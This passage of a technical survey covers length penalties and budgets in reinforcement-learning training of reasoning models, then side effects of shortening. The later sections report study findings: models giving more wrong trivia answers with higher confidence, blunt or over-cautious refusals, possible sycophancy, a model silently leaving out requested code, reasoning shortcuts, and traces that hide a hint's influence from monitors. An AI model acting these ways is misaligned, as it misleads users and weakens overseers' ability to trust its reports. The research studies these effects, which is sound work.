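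On Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model, DLER more than halved the average length but lowered the AIME score from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers suspect that public training problems are too easy for such a model. They recovered the loss without more training by taking the largest quarter of DLER's weight changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The resulting model's traces were still 46% shorter than the original's.

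Truncation is harder to justify for visible answers than for reasoning. Long reasoning that has gone wrong is often useless, but a chat answer that is slightly too long may still be the best one. With a limit of 300 tokens, the best answer in the four-answer example would get zero reward, less than the almost empty one. None of DLER's experiments covered open-ended answers.

### A developer's penalty on reflection words

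A trainer can also penalize particular words rather than overall length. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a penalty for the Instruct version of Mellum2, which is meant to answer without writing out long reasoning. The developers count words and phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me think" in each correct response and multiply its reward by a factor that falls in three steps as the count rises. The penalty is thus both gated and multiplicative. They don't apply it to the reasoning mode, where such words serve a purpose.

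Near the end of training, math responses contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21. Together, these figures suggest that responses shrank from very roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The drop in length suggests that the model mostly stopped rechecking its work, rather than rechecking it in different words to avoid the penalty. Penalizing listed words protects warnings better than penalizing total tokens, because a warning that contains none of the listed words isn't penalized. For the same reason, the word penalty has no effect on restated questions and closing offers.

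## Scheduling the length pressure during training

Most of the penalties described so far keep the same strength throughout training. A trainer can instead start with little or no length pressure and raise it once the model solves problems reliably, or adjust it after every batch. The bonus in the Conciseness Reward Model, by contrast, shrinks during training. The experiments below all trained models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, so their results concern reasoning traces.

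### Whether a constant penalty must cost accuracy

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, argue that any constant penalty stops a model short of its most accurate length. Let Acc(L) be the accuracy of traces with L tokens. They assume that accuracy rises with length up to some point L\* and stays level after that. With a penalty of λ per token, training maximises

J(L) = Acc(L) − λL

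At the best length, L_s, one more token adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs:

slope of Acc at L_s = λ

The slope is zero from L\* onwards, so it can't equal a positive λ. L_s must therefore be below L\*, where accuracy is still short of its maximum.

The derivation is sound if the slope falls smoothly to zero, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is. Suppose accuracy follows a curve that rises from 40% without reasoning to 80% at 4,000 tokens:

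Acc(L) = 0.8 − 0.4 × (1 − L/4,000)²

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Best length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 or more | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 3,800 | 79.9% |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 77.5% |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 70.0% |

If the model would otherwise write 10,000 tokens, the smallest penalty cuts 6,200 of them and lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. On this curve, the accuracy loss grows with the square of the penalty, so a penalty ten times as large lowers accuracy a hundred times as much. If accuracy instead rose in a straight line and levelled off abruptly at L\*, a penalty smaller than the slope of that line would not lower accuracy at all.

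Liu, Cao and colleagues propose a schedule that rewards length while accuracy is improving, then penalises it more and more. But this schedule also ends with a positive penalty, so the same derivation applies. They describe its final accuracy as approximately the maximum, which is equally true of a small constant penalty. They also offer a proof that the schedule earns at least as much reward as a constant penalty, but the proof compares the two lengths under the schedule's final penalty, for which the scheduled length is optimal by definition.

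Bingo combines the schedule with a penalty on tokens that a small text-compression model rates as uninformative. The schedule applies only to informative tokens in wrong responses. The trainer decides when to switch from rewarding these tokens to penalizing them by fitting a straight line to recent batch accuracy and checking whether accuracy is still rising. The table shows accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with mean tokens in brackets.

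| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | TheoremQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a length reward | 85.4% (1,310) | 81.4% (2,771) | 32.3% (4,146) | 26.7% (6,961) |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 86.4% (1,155) | 82.6% (2,395) | 34.8% (3,560) | 36.7% (5,771) |
| Schedule alone | 84.3% (955) | 79.0% (2,204) | 33.9% (2,632) | 30.0% (5,047) |
| Penalty on uninformative tokens alone | 86.7% (742) | 81.4% (1,734) | 36.0% (2,841) | 40.0% (5,138) |
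| Both (Bingo) | 87.0% (563) | 82.2% (894) | 36.8% (1,648) | 33.3% (2,943) |

Arora and Zanette's penalty has a constant coefficient, yet it raised accuracy on all four benchmarks. The derivation doesn't describe this penalty exactly, because it compares a correct response's length with the lengths of other correct responses. Shorter traces are also less likely to hit the 8,192-token limit, which probably helped on AIME. The schedule alone produced shorter traces than the penalty but was less accurate on every benchmark. It was more useful combined with the penalty, roughly halving the tokens on MATH500 without lowering accuracy.

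A better argument for scheduling is that the accuracy curve changes as the model learns. If a penalty makes traces short too early, the model may never try longer approaches it could have learned from. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that aggressive shortening reduced exploration and then accuracy, and that training on very easy problems made traces collapse quickly. Its method, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty to only some of the groups in each batch. The paper reports traces 47.3% shorter with accuracy 1.48% higher, but found accuracy hard to maintain when too many groups had the penalty.

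### Shrinking the budget in steps

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, use a curriculum, meaning a planned progression from an easier task to a harder one. The model starts with a generous token budget, which then shrinks according to this rule:

B(t) = max(1, B₀ × γ^floor(t/T))

Here t is the training step, B₀ the starting budget, γ the factor that multiplies the budget at each cut, and T the number of steps between cuts. The floor function rounds down. With B₀ = 400, γ = 0.5 and T = 100, the budget is 400 tokens for the first 100 steps, 200 tokens for the next 100 steps and 100 tokens for the 100 steps after that.

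The prompt asks the model to use exactly the current budget. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for correctness, length and format. The length score rises linearly from zero to its maximum as the response approaches the budget, then falls linearly back to zero at twice the budget. With a budget of 100 tokens, responses of 50 and 150 tokens both get half the maximum. The length score doesn't depend on correctness, and it rewards the model for filling the budget even if the extra text is padding.

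The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a token budget that fell from 256 to 179, 125 and finally 87. They compared it with the same model trained at 87 tokens throughout. SVAMP and GSM+ contain altered versions of grade-school problems.

| Training | GSM8K | Tokens on GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 87 | 82.7% | 87 | 77.7% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum from 256 to 87 | 86.2% | 89 | 85.0% | 67.6% |

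Before training, the model scored 83.6% on GSM8K with 258 tokens. The fixed budget therefore lowered accuracy slightly, while the curriculum raised it at almost the same final length. In separate runs on MATH500, the curriculum scored 43.4% with 137 tokens and the fixed budget 38.8% with 179. Hammoud and colleagues appear to have used the same 500 problems for training and testing in the MATH500 runs, so the GSM8K runs are better evidence.

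The fixed budget of 87 tokens was also at a disadvantage because any response over 174 tokens got a length score of zero. The untrained model averaged 258 tokens, so unless the instruction in the prompt had already shortened its responses, cutting a typical one to 200 tokens would not have raised its length score. The curriculum began with a budget close to the model's natural length, where every change in length affected the score. Some of the curriculum's advantage may therefore come from the shape of the length score, and a fairer comparison would use a fixed budget with a length score that never drops to zero.

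The ablations varied one choice at a time:

| Change in budget from 256 to 87 | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut, halfway through | 86.8% | 9.8% | 52.4% | 248 |
| Three cuts by the same factor | 86.2% | 37.4% | 57.9% | 135 |
| Seven cuts by the same factor | 84.7% | 38.4% | 57.9% | 115 |
| Three cuts of the same size | 86.3% | 42.8% | 60.0% | 140 |
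| Three cuts by the same factor, no reward for filling the budget | 84.6% | 30.8% | 55.0% | 94 |

Cutting the token budget by the same amount each time keeps it higher in the middle of training, at about 200 and 143 tokens instead of 179 and 125. This schedule gave the best average accuracy, with the largest gain on harder problems. However, there is only one figure for each schedule and no measure of how much results vary between runs.

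The run with a single budget cut did very badly on MATH500. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that cutting the budget so late harms performance on hard problems. But the run's traces on MATH500 averaged 336 tokens, the longest of the three runs that varied the number of cuts, so a lack of room to reason can't explain the result.

In the last row, every response within the budget gets the full length score. The model used fewer tokens but was less accurate. Since the two versions ended at different lengths, the comparison doesn't show that rewarding the model for using its full budget helps at a given length.

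Changing the reward weights had a clearer effect. With a weight of 0.3 on correctness and 0.6 on length, the model scored 85.4% on GSM8K with 92.3 tokens. Swapping the weights raised accuracy to 87.3% and the token count to 93.5. The extra weight on length had therefore saved only about one token while lowering accuracy by about two points, though Hammoud and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and length. They tested a single model with budgets of at most 256 tokens, while many reasoning models write thousands, so a good schedule for those models could be quite different.

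### Waiting until accuracy improves

A schedule fixed in advance can tighten before the model is ready. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, instead make the penalty depend on the model's progress. Their lazy length penalty applies only when three conditions hold:

1. The response is correct.
2. Training accuracy has begun to improve stably.
3. The response is longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance.

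For example, if the shortest correct response has 800 tokens and the tolerance is 200, a correct response of 950 tokens keeps its full reward and one of 1,400 tokens loses some. The tolerance leaves room for a check or an extra step. The length pressure also stops once all correct responses have similar lengths, whereas a penalty that compares each response with the group's average length continues.

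On logic problems, the method reduced response length by 40% and raised performance by 14 points. On mathematics, it cut length by 33% and preserved performance. These lengths are averages over the training steps, so the savings in the finished model may differ.

*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses an accuracy threshold. Below the threshold there is no penalty, and above it the penalty grows as accuracy improves. The penalty for a response is proportional to

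(length − length of shortest correct response) / window

where the trainer sets the window in tokens and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With a shortest correct response of 800 tokens and a window of 1,000, a response of 1,300 tokens gets half the maximum penalty.

Short-RL (2025), as described in Zhu and Li's survey, penalises only correct responses and drops the penalty entirely if batch accuracy falls. Lee and colleagues credit its restriction to correct responses with improving stability, but consider the reason an open question. Batch accuracy also depends on which problems are in the batch, so this rule could drop the penalty because the problems are harder, even if the model has not become worse.

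### Adjusting the penalty to meet a length target

A constant weight is hard to choose because the right value depends on how much redundant text the model currently writes, which changes during training (*Thinking Fast and Right*, 2025). With LACONIC and LEASH, the trainer chooses a target length instead, and the method adjusts the weight automatically.

Both start from a constrained problem, which is to maximise accuracy while keeping the average length at or below a target B. A standard technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, turns the constraint into a penalty with weight λ. After each batch, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, update the weight as follows:

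new λ = λ + η × (mean length / B − 1)

The step size η controls how fast λ changes, and λ must stay between zero and a ceiling. Suppose B is 2,000 tokens, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.100.

1. The first batch averages 3,000 tokens, which is 50% over the target. The new λ is 0.100 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.105.
2. The second batch averages 1,600 tokens, which is 20% under it. The new λ is 0.105 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.103.

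If responses stay under the target, λ eventually reaches zero and training continues as ordinary GRPO. The reward for each response is:

reward = correctness − λ × max(0, length / B − 1)

After the first update, a correct response of 3,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.105 × 0.5, or about 0.95, while correct responses of 2,000 tokens or fewer earn 1. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tried a version without the maximum, so every token below the target earned a bonus. Responses collapsed early in training. The run later recovered, but its final accuracy was lower than LACONIC's (47.4% against 48.3%) and its responses were longer (3,281 tokens against 2,119).

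*Leash* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same update and also penalises only the excess over the target. It gives 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, then limits the penalised reward to the range from −1 to 1. Li, Ma and colleagues introduce this limit to prevent extreme rewards, but it also restricts the length penalty to correct responses, because a wrong response already has the minimum reward. LACONIC penalises long wrong responses too.

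In both methods, GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens λ's control over the length pressure, because it cancels λ when all attempts at a problem are correct. The pressure on such a problem disappears only when λ reaches exactly zero or all attempts are within the target. Li, Ma and colleagues probably reduced this effect by removing training problems that a 4-billion-parameter model always or never solved.

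LACONIC shortened traces considerably with little loss of accuracy. The table gives averages over four math benchmarks.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Tokens | DeepSeek-1.5B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| Plain GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

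LACONIC's headline reductions in trace length, 52% and 71%, are relative to the models before this training. Plain GRPO, which has no length penalty, also shortened traces by 33% and 51%. LACONIC's training capped responses at about 4,000 tokens, far fewer than the DeepSeek model normally wrote. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that a short limit in training may itself make models prefer shorter outputs, which makes it unclear how much the length reward contributes. Compared with plain GRPO, LACONIC shortened traces by 29% and 40% and was slightly more accurate.

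A token target is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but the trainer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter outputs. Lowering the target from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens for DeepScaleR cut the average length from 2,462 to 1,643 tokens and accuracy from 50.3% to 47.1%.

LEASH provides a more direct test of whether adjusting λ helps, because Li, Ma and colleagues also trained each model with λ fixed at its starting value. These are averages over four competition benchmarks:

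| Model and target | Before training | Constant λ | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

The adjusted version gave shorter and more accurate answers than the constant one in the first two comparisons, but the two were almost identical in the third. The comparisons used only one constant value for each target, 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one, so a different constant might have matched the adjusted version. Adjustment also didn't prevent a loss of more than five points when the larger model had a tight target.

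### The case against explicit penalties

Some researchers think trainers should avoid length penalties altogether. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models with two kinds of penalty, one based on a fixed limit and one from Kimi k1.5, at weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. Higher weights shortened responses faster, but accuracy also fell faster.

They also measured the correlation between length and correctness among attempts at the same problem. It was negative at first, meaning shorter attempts were more often right, and then moved towards zero. They interpret this as a shift from overthinking towards underthinking, in which the penalty first removes redundant text and then starts to remove useful reasoning.

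The length limit could explain part of this pattern. Training stopped responses at 8,192 tokens, but the two Qwen3 models averaged more than 12,000 tokens on competition problems before training, so many long attempts may have failed only because they were cut off. As responses got shorter, fewer would have hit the limit and the negative correlation would have weakened, even if the penalty had removed no useful reasoning.

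Their alternative, implicit compression regularisation (ICR), in effect adds a constant to the advantage of the shortest correct response in each group after GRPO has normalised the rewards. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, ICR gives the shortest one a small positive advantage and leaves the others at zero. This still favours short responses, but the standard deviation can't magnify the preference. One weakness is that the shortest correct response may be a lucky guess, which ICR would then reinforce.

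The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks, with mean tokens in brackets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 69.5% (5,689) | 70.6% (5,998) | 60.6% (7,384) |
| Fixed-limit penalty | 66.3% (4,712) | 67.6% (4,311) | 61.6% (5,585) |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty | 60.3% (2,993) | 64.4% (3,967) | 60.6% (5,792) |
| ICR | 71.3% (4,716) | 71.7% (5,133) | 61.7% (6,448) |
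| ICR and fixed-limit penalty | 67.5% (4,101) | 68.4% (3,838) | 62.6% (5,058) |

The strongest evidence for ICR comes from Qwen3-4B, where ICR was five points more accurate than the fixed-limit penalty at the same length. For the DeepSeek model, the fixed-limit penalty used a quarter fewer tokens than plain GRPO and was a point more accurate, which contradicts the paper's claim that a length penalty "inevitably incurs a performance loss". Combining the penalty with ICR gave the best result for that model.

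*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves length out of the reward. It puts three problems in one prompt and gives the model 5,120 tokens to solve them all. The reward is the share of problems the model solves, plus a score for the right format. If the model solves the first two problems in 2,400 tokens each, only 320 remain for the third. If it then runs out of tokens, it gets two thirds of the accuracy reward. Shorter solutions to the first two could leave enough tokens to solve the third and get the full accuracy reward.

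When the models were tested on one problem at a time, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 16 to 32% fewer tokens and became more accurate on all five benchmarks. Its largest gain, from 70.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2025, amounts to four problems out of 30. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40 to 63% fewer tokens and improved on three benchmarks, but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 and from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500. The abstract's claim that the method consistently maintains or improves accuracy is therefore wrong for the smaller model. These results compare each model with its own starting point, so some of the gains may come from further training on mathematics.

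Yang, Ma and colleagues argue that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties because the model loses nothing by using tokens within the budget. In their setup, though, a token used on one problem isn't available for the next, so the model does lose something when the budget is tight. LACONIC and LEASH also combine the two approaches, enforcing a constraint through a penalty. The difference may still matter for training stability. Yang, Ma and colleagues report that training with explicit penalties collapsed into truncated, wrong answers, but this doesn't always happen, since LEASH's runs with a constant λ shortened traces by 18 to 58% without collapsing.

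Much of this dispute depends on how well researchers tuned the penalties. Wang, Deng and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for the fixed-limit penalty in their main comparison and didn't try a smaller one. In the GR3 experiments, a constant penalty gave higher accuracy than plain GRPO when it was weak enough, so poor results at high weights don't show that penalties always fail.

A smaller weight might not have made the penalties work in Wang, Deng and colleagues' experiments, because their version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. To find out whether the weight or the division was responsible, a researcher would have to try several smaller weights, with and without the division, and compare the models at equal length.

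### Schedules for visible answers

None of these teams tested a length schedule while training a model on open-ended visible answers. Li, Ma and colleagues applied the LEASH schedule only to math problems, though they report that it also shortened responses on instruction-following tasks while performance stayed competitive. Hammoud and colleagues leave open-ended generation to future work, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues do the same for dialogue and summarisation.

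The closest result comes from GR3's chat training, where α was constant but the pressure on length probably increased by itself late in training. No run compared this with a deliberate schedule.

The methods above would also need changes for chat. A lazy penalty depends on finding the shortest correct response, but a chat answer can be correct and still omit a warning. If the trainer waits for a reward model's score to level off before applying the penalty, and that score favours length, the answers could fill with padding while the penalty stays off.

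With a single target of 300 tokens, LACONIC would penalise a useful 600-token essay but not a mostly padded 150-token answer to a request to convert miles to kilometres. To avoid this, a trainer would need a separate target for each kind of request, or a reward that depends on what the extra text contains.

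## What models lose when they are trained to be shorter

Studies of length control usually report accuracy on benchmarks similar to the training problems, and an ungated length penalty can make that accuracy collapse. A model can also keep its benchmark scores but get worse in other ways, such as answering factual questions less reliably or refusing requests without giving a reason.

### Factual accuracy in visible answers

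Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a plain additive penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The experiments used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value using different random seeds. The two nonzero length penalties are fairly strong. On RewardBench2, another Skywork reward model scored good answers 10.7 points higher than bad ones on average. If the scale is similar here, a bad answer could make up that gap at λ = 8 by being 134 tokens shorter.

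The researchers then tested the models on questions from two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options, and the models also had to state how likely their answers were to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per chat answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
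| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

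The strongest length penalty (λ = 8) shortened chat answers by 17% and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. RLHF without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the loss. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were of borderline statistical significance.

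Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as overconfidence, but the model mostly became less accurate rather than more confident. Its accuracy fell by 15 points and its stated confidence rose by 4, which widened the gap between them from 24 to 43 points.

It isn't clear why accuracy fell. A trivia answer is usually a name or a date, so the penalty can't have removed much useful text from it. The stable MMLU score suggests the model kept its general knowledge, although choosing a letter is easier than recalling a name. Some of the wrong answers could be refusals, which the researchers didn't count. They consider this unlikely, but they cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who saw over-cautious refusals from policies trained with the same kind of penalty.

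### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues interpret their result as reward bias substitution, in which correcting one flaw in the reward shifts training pressure onto another. They distinguish this from overcorrection, where quality falls but no other flaw grows.

Suppose a model answers a factual question and adds, "I'm not certain, so please check this." The reward model adds 0.2 for the extra length and subtracts 0.15 for sounding less confident. These two flaws nearly cancel, so the sentence raises the score by 0.05. If a trainer removes the credit for length, the sentence lowers the score by 0.15. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of including the sentence by about 1.65 with the length credit and by about 0.22 without it. A change meant to remove padding therefore also makes the model less likely to give a useful warning.

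The paper also works out a simplified case in which length, confidence and quality follow correlated normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the credit that the reward gives per unit of length, and ρ the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. Removing the credit for length then changes the trained policy's average confidence as follows:

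change in confidence = −ρ × a / β

If longer answers tend to be less confident, ρ is negative and confidence rises. With ρ = −0.3, a = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The formula doesn't include how the reward model scores confidence, so confidence can rise even if the reward model doesn't give confident answers higher scores.

The same formula applies to quality, with ρ as the correlation between length and quality. If longer answers tend to be better, no longer rewarding length lowers average quality. These shifts occur in the policy's new answers, so a trainer who tests the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of responses can miss them.

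A length penalty may remove expressions of doubt along with padding if models write more when they are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that models do this, but they studied models that were told to be concise rather than trained to be.

*One Bias After Another* found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work in which reward models gave otherwise identical answers higher scores when the stated confidence was higher. Human raters have a similar bias against expressions of uncertainty, and reward models may learn it from them.

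The researchers didn't test this route directly in the GRPO experiment. They didn't count hedges in the trained models' answers or measure how much the reward model's preference for confidence affected training. They suggest comparing the reward model's scores with stated confidence across answers to the same prompt, controlling for length.

The reward model had other flaws that training could exploit. In a separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe, researchers rewrote answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model judged to be faults, including invented quotations and supporting details. The audit didn't cover expressed confidence.

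The experiment trained one small policy with one reward model on one set of prompts, so it can show that a length penalty may damage factual accuracy, but not how often this happens. Training also cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long explanations. The penalty had no gate, and its strength stayed the same throughout. A multiplicative penalty such as GR3's might do less harm, but Li and colleagues didn't report tests of factual recall or stated confidence in their chat experiments.

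### Agreement with the user

A length penalty might also favour answers that agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour, and those that did were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post.

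One plausible reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. A length penalty could then reward agreement simply because it is shorter. But the data are observational, and the result depends on how agreement is measured. When the researchers used a separate prompt to ask each model whether the poster was at fault, the difference in length was only 15 characters and not statistically significant. Because these verdicts came from a separate prompt, they may not match the longer responses.

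The GRPO runs didn't show a clear increase in sycophancy. The researchers asked the models questions and then challenged their answers. Without the penalty, the models changed 58% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. The figure was 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, and neither increase was significant. This test measures how often models change correct factual answers when challenged, which may not predict how often they take a user's side in a personal conflict.

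Agreement with users may increase with either shorter or longer answers, depending on the training, according to two other studies cited in the paper. In one, fine-tuning models on warmer conversations shortened responses from 877 to 734 characters and made the models more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. In the other, training a policy to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also made it more sycophantic.

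### Missing explanations and code

Two researchers tested a wider range of side effects in a project of about two weeks. They trained Qwen3-4B and another small reasoning model on mathematics with the gated penalty from Arora and Zanette, and also tested models from the original work. The penalty in the new runs counted tokens in both the reasoning trace and the visible answer. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up during training, although the researchers checked only one attempt per problem each time.

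They then gave three of the models about 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Compared with the same training without a length penalty, the share of blunt refusals was about 5 percentage points higher for Qwen3-4B, 8 for a DeepSeek model and 3 for a Nemotron model. Refusals with an explanation became less common, and the models complied with about the same share of requests. A blunt refusal may be just as safe, but someone with a legitimate purpose doesn't learn what the problem was or how to rephrase the request.

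In a coding test, the models had to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the complete program. The most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B often wrote the new function correctly but copied the class only up to where the old method had been, leaving out the methods after it.

On the two tasks where accuracy fell most, none of the methods the model left out needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully. They therefore regard the omission as mild laziness, since the model still did the essential part of the task. But the user had asked for the complete program, and anyone who replaced the old class with the model's version would lose working code. A language model that read the reasoning traces couldn't detect the omission.

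The researchers found no clear difference on ordinary chat requests between training with and without the penalty. They compared answers to 100 prompts from WildBench, a collection of real conversations. A language model judged the answers for confident hallucinations, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information.

A test with 100 prompts can miss moderate changes. For example, a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of answers with too little information could be due to chance. The models had also learned to be brief on math problems, so the test doesn't show what happens when a trainer directly penalises the length of chat answers.

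Correcting a reward model for length can cause a related loss of detail. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested length-balanced training pairs and a two-headed reward model like ODIN's. Both corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. A policy trained with such a reward model could learn to leave out detail that readers want.

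### Shortcuts in reasoning traces

In theory, a gated length penalty doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Arora and Zanette prove this for an idealised model that can learn any distribution over responses, assuming every prompt has at least one correct response. Under their penalty, a correct response never earns less reward than a wrong one, so the policy with the highest average reward always answers correctly.

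In practice, training is limited to a few hundred or a few thousand steps on particular kinds of problems, so a shortcut that works on those problems can carry over to tasks where it fails. In the two-week project, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model answered correctly in 94% of attempts, usually by going through the text word by word. After 100 steps of training with a length penalty, accuracy fell to 84%.

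In half of the wrong attempts, the penalised model checked the text one paragraph at a time and reported no errors. It chose this method at the start of the trace, so the training had changed its plan as well as the wording of each step. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word. The model could still do the task, but it was less likely than before to check each word without a reminder.

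This is weak evidence about how common such shortcuts are. The test used one text with one error and 100 attempts per model, and the difference is about 2.3 standard errors. It also compared the penalised model with the original, so some of the change could come from the math training rather than the penalty.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Developers can read reasoning traces to check what influenced a model's answer. This works only if the traces are faithful, meaning they reflect how the model reached the answer. A length penalty could make traces less faithful by encouraging the model to leave out an influence that doesn't help it solve the problem.

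The two-week project tested this on about 5,000 MMLU questions. The model answered each question once normally and once with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace acknowledged that influence.

By their account, Arora and Zanette had used a similar test and found that a length penalty made traces less faithful. The later project found the opposite: faithfulness increased as the penalty became stronger and the traces became shorter. The two sides used different definitions:

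- Arora and Zanette searched the trace for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Any mention of the hint counted as faithful.
- The later researchers asked a language model whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. A trace that mentioned the professor but claimed to reason independently counted as unfaithful.

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose that, among answers that switch to the hint, training lowers the share whose traces mention the hint from 60% to 40%, but raises the share whose traces cite it as a basis for the answer from 20% to 30%. The keyword measure then falls while the stricter measure rises.

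The later researchers found such a difference when they tested models from the original paper. Their results with the keyword method were consistent with the original ones for all but one model, but under their own definition, faithfulness rose with the penalty. Moving the hint to another part of the prompt also changed the rates considerably, so neither set of percentages is a fixed property of the models.

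The stricter definition is better for judging whether a trace accurately explains the answer. If the model relied on the professor but wrote that the professor had no influence, the trace is misleading. The keyword measure is still useful to a monitor, because even a misleading mention shows that the hint was there. Both measures cover only cases where the model switched its answer to the hinted one, and training may change which cases those are.

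Shorter traces were more faithful in general, but this explained only part of the increase. When the researchers combined the original model's faithfulness at each length with the penalised model's distribution of lengths, about 59% of the increase remained unexplained for the strongest penalty. They tested several other explanations but didn't find a convincing one.

They also asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant influence. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to report using it. This remained true when they gave it the original model's trace, so the difference didn't come only from what the trace contained.

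### A broader test of faithfulness and monitoring

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of controlling response length when training Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on competition mathematics. ThinkPrune truncates responses at a fixed limit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. The third uses Kimi k1.5's rule.

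The researchers defined faithfulness by how much a trace helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, they showed other language models one patient's record, the trained model's diagnosis and its trace, then asked them to predict its diagnosis for a similar patient. If a is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is:

faithfulness = (a with trace − a without trace) / (1 − a without trace)

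If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the prediction errors, so the score is 33%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and setting, but some models kept or improved their scores with much shorter traces.

| Model and training | Reduction in trace length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B-Think, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
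| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Kimi k1.5's rule | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi k1.5's rule | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from less consistent answers. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no trace can make its answers fully predictable. Across the 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in trace length.

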